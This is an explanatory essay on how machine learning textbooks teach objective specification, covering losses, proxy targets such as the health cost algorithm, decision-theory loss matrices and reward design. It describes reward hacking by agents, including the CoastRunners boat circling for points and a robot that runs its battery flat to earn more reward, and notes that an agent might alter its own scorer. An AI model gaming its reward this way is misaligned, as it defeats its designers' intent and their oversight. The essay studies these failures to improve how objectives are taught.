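# How machine learning courses and textbooks teach objective specification, and what practitioners do as a result

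## What it means to specify an objective

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out all the rules. A programmer supplies data, a model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure that changes those numbers to improve the model's performance. Performance has to be measured by something a computer can calculate. The quantity that training improves, or that people use to choose one system over another, is called the *objective*. It may be a count of errors to reduce or a game score to increase. *Objective specification* is the work of turning what people want into such a quantity and checking that the two agree.

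Someone specifies an objective for every machine learning system, well or badly. Textbooks and courses also have to teach methods for improving an objective once it exists, and they have limited room for the two subjects. Practitioners, meaning anyone who builds or trains these systems in research or industry, need both.

### One system, from wish to metric

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to rank patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial ranking algorithm, with unusual access to its inputs, predictions and objective. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people in the United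 States each year.

The health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. This is a question of cause and effect, because it depends on how each patient would fare with the programme and without it, and no medical record contains both outcomes. The health systems' first choice is therefore to assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most, which turns the problem into one of predicting those needs. An MIT economics course lists this as the "key assumption" in its 2025 slides, which are on MIT OpenCourseWare.

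The next choice is the *target variable*, the recorded quantity that the model has to predict. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) point out that an algorithm predicts a specific variable in a specific dataset, and no variable is named "future health needs". The developers picked each patient's total medical costs over the coming year, which insurance claims record. Cost is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for health needs. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use the term "proxy label" for such a target, where the thing of interest may be difficult or impossible to measure. The developers could have chosen other proxies, such as only the avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of a patient's active chronic conditions.

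Training then needs a *loss function*, a formula that measures how bad a prediction is. Suppose five patients look identical in last year's records, but this year four of them cost $1,000 and one costs $96,000. The model must give all five the same prediction. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction is the average, $20,000. If the loss is the plain size of the error, the best prediction is the middle value, $1,000, and the one expensive patient has no influence on it. The right choice of loss depends on how much it matters to the health system if the model misses the rare expensive patient, so the data alone can't determine it.

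The last element is the *metric*, the number people use to judge the trained system. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The algorithm did well on cost for both Black and White patients. Among those with the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and his co-authors judged it on health instead. At the 97th percentile of risk, the level at which patients entered the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and unequal treatment within it. In their simulation, closing the health gap at that threshold raised the Black share of automatically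 enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the variable to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high spending, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. They treat the original choice as understandable, because the programme exists partly to save money and cost is well measured and easy to obtain. But they describe the choice of target as "perhaps the single most important decision" in building a prediction algorithm. The playbook adds that routine accuracy checks cannot reveal a wrong target, because a model can predict the wrong thing very well, so a person has to say what the right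 target would be and compare the actual target with it.

### The two standard formulas

Ranking patients is an example of *supervised learning*, in which the training data are pairs: an input $x$ (last year's claims) and a recorded answer $y$ (this year's costs). The usual account is that training looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the examples. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of an online MIT textbook on computer vision, states it under the name of empirical risk minimisation. In symbols:

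$$J(f) = \frac{\ell\big(f(x_1), y_1\big) + \ell\big(f(x_2), y_2\big) + \cdots + \ell\big(f(x_N), y_N\big)}{N}, \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J(f)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded answer, $\ell$ is the loss function, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration. The average loss $J(f)$ is called the *empirical risk*, "arg min" means "the model that makes this smallest", and $\hat{f}$ is that model. What people want enters this formula mainly through $y$, $\ell$, and the selection of the $N$ examples, and training then searches $\mathcal{F}$ for $\hat{f}$.

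The loss and the metric often differ even when everyone agrees on the target. A developer may want a classifier to make few mistakes, but minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally intractable in general. Practitioners therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which penalises a model for putting low probability on the right answer, and then report the percentage of correct answers. Raschka uses this pair as his example of an optimisation objective that differs from the evaluation metric in lecture notes for a machine learning course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

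*Reinforcement learning* has no recorded right answers. An agent (a program that acts) takes one action after another, and a *reward function* gives it a number at each step. The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the standard goal is to maximise the expected discounted return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G_t\big], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1}$$

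Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions; $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$; and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for keeping $\gamma$ below 1: an infinite sum of bounded rewards then stays finite, and people value immediate rewards more than deferred ones.

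These reasons are very different in kind, and the value of $\gamma$ can decide what the agent does. In an invented example, an agent can either collect 1 point at every step forever or finish its task, which gives 100 points after a delay of ten steps and ends the episode. Collecting points forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, collecting is worth 10 and finishing about 35, so the best policy is to finish. With $\gamma = 0.99$, collecting is worth 100 and finishing about 90, so the best policy is never to finish. The rewards are the same in both cases, so whoever picks $\gamma$, perhaps only to keep a sum finite, can change what the agent should do.

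### Given and designed objectives

The best-known definition of machine learning comes from a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Under this definition, a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. In the slides for the book, Mitchell (1997) gives the example of a program for which T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won in the world tournament, and E is the program's practice against itself.

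This definition treats P as given, like the rules of checkers, and doesn't say who chooses it. The slides then show a diagram titled "Design Choices", which sets out four decisions: the type of training experience, the function to learn, how to represent that function, and the learning algorithm. The choice of P is not among them. Mitchell does raise a real question about specification when he asks whether the training experience is representative of the performance goal, but he doesn't ask whether the goal itself is right.

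In the checkers example, P counts only wins, so a draw is worth no more than a loss. But the function that Mitchell proposes for the program to learn gives a won board 100, a lost board −100 and a drawn board 0, which puts a draw halfway between. A program that maximised the average of those values would choose a certain draw over a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, whereas a program that maximised P would gamble. The slides contain no mention of this difference, which hardly matters in a first lesson on what learning means but would matter if the program were making decisions about patients.

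An objective is *given* when a writer states it and moves on to optimisation, and *designed* when the writer asks where it came from, who chose it and how it could be wrong. Mitchell's P is given, and so is the P in course notes from Washington State University, which keep his format and add a medical example. The task is to diagnose patients, and P is the percentage correctly diagnosed. This measure treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which a doctor would not do, but the notes state it without comment.

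Plenty of teaching falls between the two. Raschka repeats Mitchell's definition, with classifying handwritten digits as the task and the percentage classified correctly as the performance measure. Yet he also includes choosing an optimisation metric and choosing an evaluation metric among five steps in approaching an application, and he suggests that students take problems such as credit card fraud and ask, "How would you measure success?" *Introduction to Learning* treats different parts of the objective differently. The chapter justifies preferring cross-entropy to a count of mistakes, but only because cross-entropy is easier to optimise, which has nothing to do with what anyone wants. For reinforcement learning, it says that "we are given a reward function". A single verdict on a whole book can therefore mislead, and it is safer to ask separately about the target, the loss, the metric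 and the reward.

Taking the objective as given is sometimes appropriate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes two jobs. People who develop reinforcement learning algorithms need a fixed objective to test them on, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. People who want an agent to do something useful also need *reward design*, and for them the loophole is a failure. Students who will only ever develop algorithms lose little if their textbook gives them the reward, but most practitioners will presumably have to design one at some point.

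### The boat race

The standard illustration of that failure is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016). Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers, who were training agents on the game, assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

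The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. In the terms above, the reward was the points, and the return was their total, which was a proxy for winning the race. The *true task metric*, the measure of success the designers cared about, would have been something like finishing position, and by that measure the agent failed completely. Scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designer wanted is called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

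The problem lay in the reward rather than in the learning algorithm, which worked. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since a weak one might never have discovered the lagoon. They present the case as badly designed *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster. That is a fair description of what the targets did, but it suggests that the researchers wrote the reward, whereas in Clark and Amodei's account the score came with the game. The game's makers presumably designed the score for human players, who already want to race. The researchers adopted it and assumed that it measured what it appeared to measure, which is how an objective taken as given causes trouble in practice. The developers who predicted medical costs did much the same with a column of insurance data.

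The boat example shows that competent researchers can misspecify an objective on a simple task and find out only by watching the agent play. It doesn't show how often this happens. Krakovna and her co-authors had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, but a rate can't be calculated from a list of failures without the total number of cases.

### What would count as evidence

It is harder to tell whether teaching contributes to such mistakes, and there are several kinds of evidence. Textbooks and lecture notes are the easiest to check, since one can look for a discussion of where rewards come from. But a lecturer may say what the notes leave out, and students skip pages. Exercises are closer to what students learn to do. A student who has read a paragraph about proxies and then completed ten assignments with the labels and metric supplied has practised optimising an objective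 but not choosing one.

Evidence about practitioners comes from interviews, surveys, published code and experiments in which researchers watch people write a reward. This evidence can show that trained people tend to accept the most readily available objective, but it can't by itself show that their courses made them do so. The developers of the patient-ranking algorithm already had cost data, had customers who cared about costs, and worked in an industry that graded its products on costs. Any of these could explain their choice without any influence from teaching. To find out whether teaching was responsible, researchers would need to compare similar people who had learned in different ways, or the same people before and after a course that treats the objective as something to design.

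## How textbooks present the loss function

A textbook on supervised learning has to introduce a loss function early, because training works by reducing it. Some authors adopt the usual formula without deriving it. Others derive it from an assumption about noise in the data, use it as a convenient substitute for counting mistakes, or start from a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. Many books use several of these approaches in turn. Only the penalty table starts from what somebody wants, and even then the author has usually chosen the penalties already.

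### Squared error as the usual choice

Bishop (2006), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a standard graduate textbook, introduces squared error on page 5 to fit a curve to ten points. He calls it "one simple choice of error function, which is widely used" and promises to motivate it later. For the moment he notes only that it is never negative, that it is zero when the curve passes through every point, and that the best curve is unique and can be calculated directly. The first two properties also hold for absolute error. Bishop generated the points from a sine wave plus random noise, so nobody depends on the curve and a reader cannot judge how much an error would matter.

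Other books start in a similar way. In *Overview of Supervised Learning*, a chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman mention that there are many ways to fit a line to data and choose least squares as "by far the most popular". *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces squared error as the most common loss for regression (predicting a number) and warns that squaring can make a model too sensitive to anomalous data. *Machine Learning: The Basics* (2018) calls squared error "quite natural" on computational and statistical grounds. *Components of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and describes the loss as "a design parameter", but the considerations it offers for designing one are again statistical and computational.

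HSF Training's *Mathematical Foundations*, a course for physicists, tells students that they needn't use squared error and suggests mean absolute error or "mean-cubed error" instead. Taken literally, mean-cubed error would give large negative values for predictions that are far too high, so training would keep pushing them up without limit. The course advises choosing the loss based on the dataset and doesn't mention what the predictions are for.

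Using squared error implies judgments about people's interests, whether or not a textbook states them. It treats predicting 10 too many as being as bad as predicting 10 too few, and one error of 10 as being as bad as a hundred errors of 1. It also treats every example in the data as equally important. These judgments may be reasonable for a given application, but a student who learns the formula as a convention has no particular reason to check them.

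### Squared error from a noise model

Bishop keeps his promise 23 pages later, with the derivation that many courses treat as the real justification. It assumes that each recorded answer is the model's prediction plus random noise, and that the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

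The probability density of seeing the answer $y_i$, if the model $f$ is right, is then

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y_i - f(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the noise in each example is independent of the others, the density of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. This product, seen as a function of $f$, is called the *likelihood*, and the method of *maximum likelihood* chooses the model that makes it largest. Taking logarithms doesn't change which model wins, and it turns the product into a sum:

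$$\ln p(y_1, \ldots, y_N \mid f) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 - \frac{N}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term doesn't involve $f$, and $1/(2\sigma^2)$ is a positive multiplier, so the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The same steps with a different noise distribution give a different loss. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, leads to absolute error. For class labels, the same method leads to cross-entropy. Deep learning courses often teach the general method of picking a probability distribution that suits the target and using the negative log-likelihood as the loss.

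All of these assumptions are about how the data arose, and data can count against them. Hastie and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors with the same distribution "seems to be at the back of our mind" when people average squared errors uniformly. But nothing in the derivation refers to the consequences of a wrong prediction, so a hospital and an insurer with the same records would get the same loss function from it, even if they used the predictions for opposite purposes.

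The argument first ran in the other direction. In 1809 Carl Friedrich Gauss, a mathematician working on the orbits of planets, began from the principle that the average of several equally good measurements is the most probable value. He then worked out which distribution of errors would make that true, and arrived at the bell curve. Textbooks now use the curve to justify squared error, which leads back to averaging. In the 1820s Gauss gave a second argument that didn't need the bell curve. He compared estimation to a game in which one can only lose, with the square of the error as the size of the loss. He conceded that this measure was arbitrary, as was Laplace's absolute error, and defended the square for its simplicity. This second argument is much closer to Bishop's page 5 than to the later derivation.

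### Which quantity each loss recovers

A model trained with squared error predicts the mean, and one trained with absolute error predicts the median, as in the example of the five patients with identical records. Let $a$ be the single number the model predicts. Under squared error, the slope of the total loss is zero when the deviations above and below $a$ cancel out, which happens at the mean. Under absolute error, raising $a$ by one unit adds 1 to the loss for every observation below it and subtracts 1 for every observation above it. These effects balance at the median, where half the observations are on each side.

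The *pinball loss* makes the two directions unequal. For a chosen number $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ell_\tau(a, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - a) & \text{if } y \ge a \\ (1-\tau)\,(a - y) & \text{if } y < a \end{cases}$$

The balance now occurs when a fraction $\tau$ of the observations lie below $a$, so $a$ is the $\tau$-quantile. When $\tau = 0.5$, this is the median again.

The difference can be expensive. Suppose customers want 8, 10, 12, 20 and 50 units of a perishable product on five days, and a shop must order the same quantity each day. Each unit the shop is short costs it 9 in lost profit and goodwill, and each unsold unit costs it 1. The table compares four possible orders.

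| Daily order | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Average percentage error | Cost to the shop over five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,708 | 54 | 34% | 470 |
| 12 | 1,528 | 52 | 37% | 420 |
| 20 | 1,208 | 60 | 75% | 300 |
| 50 | 5,708 | 150 | 278% | 150 |

Squared error recommends the mean, 20, and absolute error recommends the median, 12. The cheapest order is 50, which is the worst of the four by every standard measure of accuracy. To see why, start from an order of 20 and add one unit. The shop pays 1 more on each of the four quieter days and saves 9 on the busy day, a net gain of 5, and this continues up to 50. The pinball loss with $\tau = 9/(9+1) = 0.9$ is the shop's own cost divided by ten, so it recommends 50 as well. (Five days are of course too few to estimate a 0.9-quantile with any confidence. A real shop would want more data, but it would still want a high quantile.)

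Even with a correct noise model, the shop would have ordered too little by using squared error. Suppose demand followed a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. Squared error would be an excellent loss for learning the mean, but the best order would be about 33, because the shop would still need the 0.9-quantile.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) gives the general rule for such cases. A scoring function is *consistent* for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that quantity. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, and quantiles have their own family of scores. Whoever asks for a forecast must therefore either announce the scoring function in advance or name the quantity they want and use a scoring function consistent for it. Gneiting also warns that the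 absolute percentage error, which is common in business, is consistent for an unusual kind of median that favours severe underforecasts. In the shop's case, minimising it gives an order of 10, which is half the mean and the most expensive of the four.

Choosing which quantity to forecast doesn't completely determine the loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) credits the statistician Leonard Savage with finding, in 1971, the whole family of scores that are consistent for the mean, which includes squared error. Two people who both want the mean could use different scores from this family and disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

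The *Huber loss*, the usual remedy for squared error's sensitivity to extreme values, raises the same issue. It squares small errors but grows only linearly with large ones, so outliers have less influence. The forecast that minimizes it, which is the subject of *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), lies between the mean and the median in this example. If "large" means more than 5 units, the shop would order 13.5. Minimizing the Huber loss means treating the day with 50 sales almost like a bad measurement, although the shop has the most to lose on that day. The residuals don't show whether a point is an anomaly or the whole reason for forecasting.

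Bishop covers part of this. He proves that minimizing squared error gives the mean, and notes that minimizing absolute error gives the median. He also warns that squared error can do very badly when the target has several separate likely values. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two routes goes straight into it. This is a good reason to doubt squared error, but it comes from the shape of the data, while the shop's problem comes from its costs.

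### Substitutes for counting mistakes

For classification, where the answer is a category, textbooks usually begin with the *zero–one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of this loss is the error rate. A tiny change to a model's adjustable numbers normally leaves every classification the same, so the error rate doesn't change and training can't use it to determine which way to adjust them.

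A smooth substitute such as cross-entropy is called a *surrogate loss*. *Empirical risk minimization*, a set of notes that seems to follow Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, explains the surrogate as an upper bound on the zero–one loss that is easy to minimise. Let the true label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model give a score $s$ whose sign is its answer. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is

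$$\ell(s, y) = \log_2\left(1 + e^{-ys}\right)$$

The logistic loss, computed with base-2 logarithms, is at least 1 whenever the answer is wrong and above 0 otherwise. If its average on the training data falls to 0.05, the model can be wrong on at most 5% of those examples.

The guarantee is weaker when the loss stays high. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% for nine patients but only 0.1% for a tenth. Another gives it 80% for eight patients and 40% for two. The first makes one mistake and has a total cross-entropy of 7.9 (using natural logarithms). The second makes two mistakes but has a total of only 3.6, so training would favor it. That may well be sensible, since extreme confidence in a wrong diagnosis is dangerous, but nobody stated a preference for two less confident mistakes over one very confident one.

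Textbooks do examine how well a surrogate loss matches the number of mistakes a classifier makes. *Machine Learning: The Basics* gives an example in which squared error is lower for a classifier that mislabels some examples than for one that separates the two classes perfectly, and concludes that squared error is rarely used for classification. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, also present surrogates as replacements for the zero–one loss. These discussions compare the surrogate with the number of mistakes, which leaves open whether that number is worth minimising, since the zero–one loss treats every mistake as equally bad.

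### Tables of costs

Bishop deals with that question directly in his section on decision theory, the study of how to choose actions under uncertainty. In his example, a false alarm may lead to distress and further tests, while a missed cancer may lead to an early death. He gives a *loss matrix*, a table of numbers for how bad each combination of truth and decision is. The loss is 0 for a correct decision, 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a missed cancer. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss. If a patient has cancer with probability $p$, the expected loss is $1-p$ for a diagnosis of "cancer" and $1000p$ for a diagnosis of "healthy". The doctor should therefore diagnose cancer whenever $p$ is above $1/1001$, or about 0.1%.

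Bishop's loss matrix, which assigns a loss of 1,000 to a missed cancer and 1 to a false alarm, can rank classifiers very differently from accuracy. A few pages later, he imagines screening a population in which 1 person in 1,000 has cancer, and remarks that a classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy by calling everyone healthy. He doesn't apply the loss matrix to this example. Under that matrix, calling everyone healthy in a group of 1,000 people gives a loss of 1,000 for the one missed cancer, and calling everyone ill gives a loss of 999 for the 999 false alarms. Calling everyone ill is therefore very slightly better by Bishop's losses, even though it is right only 0.1% of the time.

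The threshold therefore depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, and Bishop doesn't discuss who chose it or how. The *Decision theory* slides from Murphy's 2007 machine learning course at the University of British Columbia contain a loss table for deciding on surgery. It assigns a loss of 100 to operating on a patient without cancer, 20 to operating on one with lung cancer, and 50 to not operating on one with lung cancer. If the only possibilities are lung cancer and no cancer, surgery has the lower expected loss when the probability of cancer is above 77%. The two tables don't contradict each other, because surgery is much worse for a healthy person than another scan. But the mathematics is the same, and changing the losses moves the threshold from 0.1% to 77%.

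Some courses explicitly present the loss as something another person sets. TU Dresden's *Bayesian Decision Theory* describes the problem as a game in which "somebody penalizes your decision according to a Loss-function". The student knows the function and has to design the best strategy against it. Sridhar's *Introduction to Decision Theory for Machine Learning* (2021), a note for a Berkeley course, tells students that a particularly egregious misclassification might carry a very large penalty, which at least connects the size of the penalty to the seriousness of the mistake. Hastie and colleagues write their classification rule for an arbitrary table of losses, then switch to the zero–one loss to get the simple rule of picking the most probable class.

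The clearest counterexample is *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), in which the loss "encodes how much the user of an algorithm cares about various kinds of mistakes". The book illustrates this with a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000, and notes that the best strategy may change if the house is worth 10,000,000. With these figures, the alarm should go off when the chance of fire is above about 1 in 1,500 in the cheaper house and 1 in 5,000 in the more expensive one. The example shows who sets the costs, which most of the others leave open. However, its loss table includes the value of the building but not harm to the people inside, and the book uses the zero–one loss for binary classification, as it acknowledges most of the literature does.

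*Decision Theory*, a University of Toronto lecture that assigns Bishop's section as reading, is equally frank. Its first step is to determine the value of every possible outcome, which it describes as "subjective and usually hard to determine". Its second step is to find the probability of each outcome under each action, with the note "That's what this course can help with". The lecture adds that usually only the order of magnitude of the values matters. This is true of many decisions, but not of the shop's, where the best order is 20 if a missing unit costs 3 times as much as a spare one and 50 if it costs 5 times as much.

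Two other texts usefully leave the choice of loss open. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon list the elements of a prediction problem and fill in each one except the last, which reads "Loss function = ?", then explain that different losses give the same strategy different risks. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, warns in its introductory chapter on machine learning that it is often difficult to find a performance measure that matches the behaviour one wants. Its example is a regression system, which could be penalised more for frequent medium-sized errors or for rare large ones, depending on the application. In the later chapter on optimisation, the book again writes the loss as a symbol. Ma (2025), in *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, notes on that chapter, contrasts minimising a known function with minimising an average loss over data, and the loss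 is fixed beforehand in both.

Abraham Wald, the statistician who founded this branch of decision theory, made the loss an input to the statistical problem in a 1939 paper, where he called it a weight function. He held that the investigator had to choose its form by first deciding how important the various errors were, given the purpose of the investigation, and that this choice was not a question for mathematics or statistics. Textbooks still treat the loss as an input, but they mostly leave out the person responsible for choosing it.

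Bishop reasonably recommends learning the probabilities first and making decisions afterwards, partly because costs may change. A bank that revises its loss matrix can apply the new costs to the old probabilities, but it would have to retrain a model that outputs only decisions. On this view, a noise model or cross-entropy is a good way to learn probabilities, and it needn't represent anyone's interests because the loss matrix will do so later. This works if the probabilities are accurate and somebody later supplies the matrix. Bishop describes the decision stage as "generally very simple, even trivial", which is true of the calculation once the costs are known.

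Bishop's exercises follow the same division. The book has 431, and six in the first chapter (1.22 to 1.27) concern loss functions. Students derive the best decision for a general loss matrix, add an option to refuse a decision with a given loss, and prove the results about the mean and the median. All six exercises start from a loss that Bishop supplies. The closest any comes to specification is the end of exercise 1.22, where students interpret a matrix with 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every mistake.

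## How textbooks present the reward

A reinforcement learning agent has no recorded answers to learn from, so its reward function has to specify almost everything people want from it. The standard textbook, the second edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has good advice on rewards, but most of it comes near the end, where many students will never read it.

### What to achieve, not how

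Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between an agent and its environment so that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They put the calculation of the reward there too, even if it happens inside a robot's own computer, because the reward "defines the task facing the agent" and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This convention is sensible for the mathematics, but it makes the reward look like a fact about the world rather than something a person wrote. If the agent is a program with access to the computer that scores it, engineers have to enforce the boundary, and they may fail.

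In Section 3.2, "Goals and Rewards", Sutton and Barto explain that the reward has to truly indicate what the designer wants, because the agent learns to maximise it. A chess program, for example, should get a reward only for winning. If it also got one for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces even if it lost the game. The designer should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Sutton and Barto recommend putting knowledge about how to play elsewhere, such as in the program's initial estimates of which positions are good.

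This advice is easy to follow in chess, where the rules define winning, but harder to follow in some of the section's other examples. Researchers have taught robots to walk by giving a reward proportional to forward motion, but a robot sliding on its belly would earn that reward too. A robot that collects empty drink cans might get a negative reward "when somebody yells at it", which it could avoid by behaving well or by staying out of earshot. Sutton and Barto don't discuss these possibilities.

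A fuller version of the can-collecting example gives the robot 1 point for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue and recharge it. One rescue therefore cancels out three cans, and the book doesn't explain why the penalty is 3. Suppose that a search on a high battery has a 50% chance of leaving it low, and that a search on a low battery has a 50% chance of running it flat. Let $c$ be the average number of cans per successful search. A robot that always recharges when low makes an average of two searches per recharge and earns $2c/3$ points per step. A robot that always searches until its battery dies makes an average of three successful searches per rescue and earns $(3c-3)/4$ points per step, which is more whenever $c$ is above 9. When cans are that plentiful, the best policy is to keep searching until the battery dies and then wait to be rescued, which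 the owner probably didn't intend.

Some exercises make students think about such effects. In exercise 3.7, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, doesn't discount, and sees no improvement. Sutton and Barto ask whether the designer has effectively communicated the goal. The robot doesn't improve because escaping after a million steps earns the same reward as escaping after ten. In exercise 3.16, they ask what happens if the designer adds a constant to every reward in such a task. If the reward for each step in the maze is −1 and the designer adds 2, it becomes +1, and the best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

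The longest discussion is section 17.4, "Designing Reward Signals", in the final chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. They call reward design critical to any application, and note that it can be easy when the goal is a high score in a well-defined game but hard for something like a household robot. They acknowledge that designers usually work by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, watches what the agent learns, changes the reward and tries again, judging each attempt by the same criteria the reward is meant to capture. Researchers have since studied this practice in experts.

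They then describe several alternatives. One is to start with an easier reward and move gradually towards the real one, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did when training animals. Another is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It can't recover the expert's reward exactly, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour. A third is to have a computer search through candidate rewards, training an agent on each and scoring the results with a "high-level" objective. Somebody still has to write that objective, so the problem of specification remains.

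Experiments with such searches found that an agent with limited time, information or computing power may get closer to the designer's goal if its reward is something else. Sutton and Barto compare this with evolution, which gave animals a liking for certain tastes because they can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods. They add that such a reward can be harmful when the environment changes. This discussion is in section 17.4, so a student who stops at section 3.2 learns only that the reward should express the designer's goal.

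### Five pages out of 478

Some people in AI safety complain that reinforcement learning textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest of the book on how to maximise it. Sutton and Barto's book has 478 pages of main text, excluding the last chapter's bibliographical notes, and about five of them (1%) cover what the reward should be. Section 3.2 takes up about one page, section 17.4 about three, and the relevant exercises and the final section's passages on the dangers of badly chosen rewards add roughly one more. The chapters on methods of learning and planning fill almost 290 pages, and the two on psychology and neuroscience fill another 80.

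Taken literally, the complaint is too harsh. Half a page in 300 would be about 0.8 of a page in a book of this length, and Sutton and Barto give the subject six times as much. But they still spend nearly 60 pages on methods for every page on choosing a reward. A more generous count might include the discussions of discounting and the rewards in the case studies, but even tripling the total would only bring it to 3% of the book.

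Page counts are a crude measure, since algorithms need derivations and so take more space than a warning about chess. The position of the material probably matters more. In their preface, Sutton and Barto recommend the first ten chapters for a one-semester course. A class that follows this plan reads section 3.2 but not section 17.4, so it gets about one page and a few exercises on choosing rewards. This page contains the advice to reward only the real goal, but it doesn't cover what to do when that fails or how designers work in practice.

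Some other texts give the subject more prominence. Graesser and Keng's *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a short chapter on it, *Rewards*, which describes reward design as one of the field's fundamental problems. The chapter covers the scale, size and frequency of rewards and how agents might exploit them, and ends with simple guidelines. Newer material on language models often starts from the reward's defects. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training these models with human feedback, tells students that "the reward is a proxy" and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A few university courses now give reward design its own lecture.

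### Bonuses that cancel out

Both of Sutton and Barto's sections warn against rewarding subgoals. The temptation is strong, however, because an agent that gets a reward only at the end may wander for a very long time before it finds one. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising that state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, its reward changes from $r$ to

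$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a path of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle of the path contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel, leaving only the terms at the two ends of the path. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does. The term at the end of the path vanishes if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, or if the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy doesn't change.

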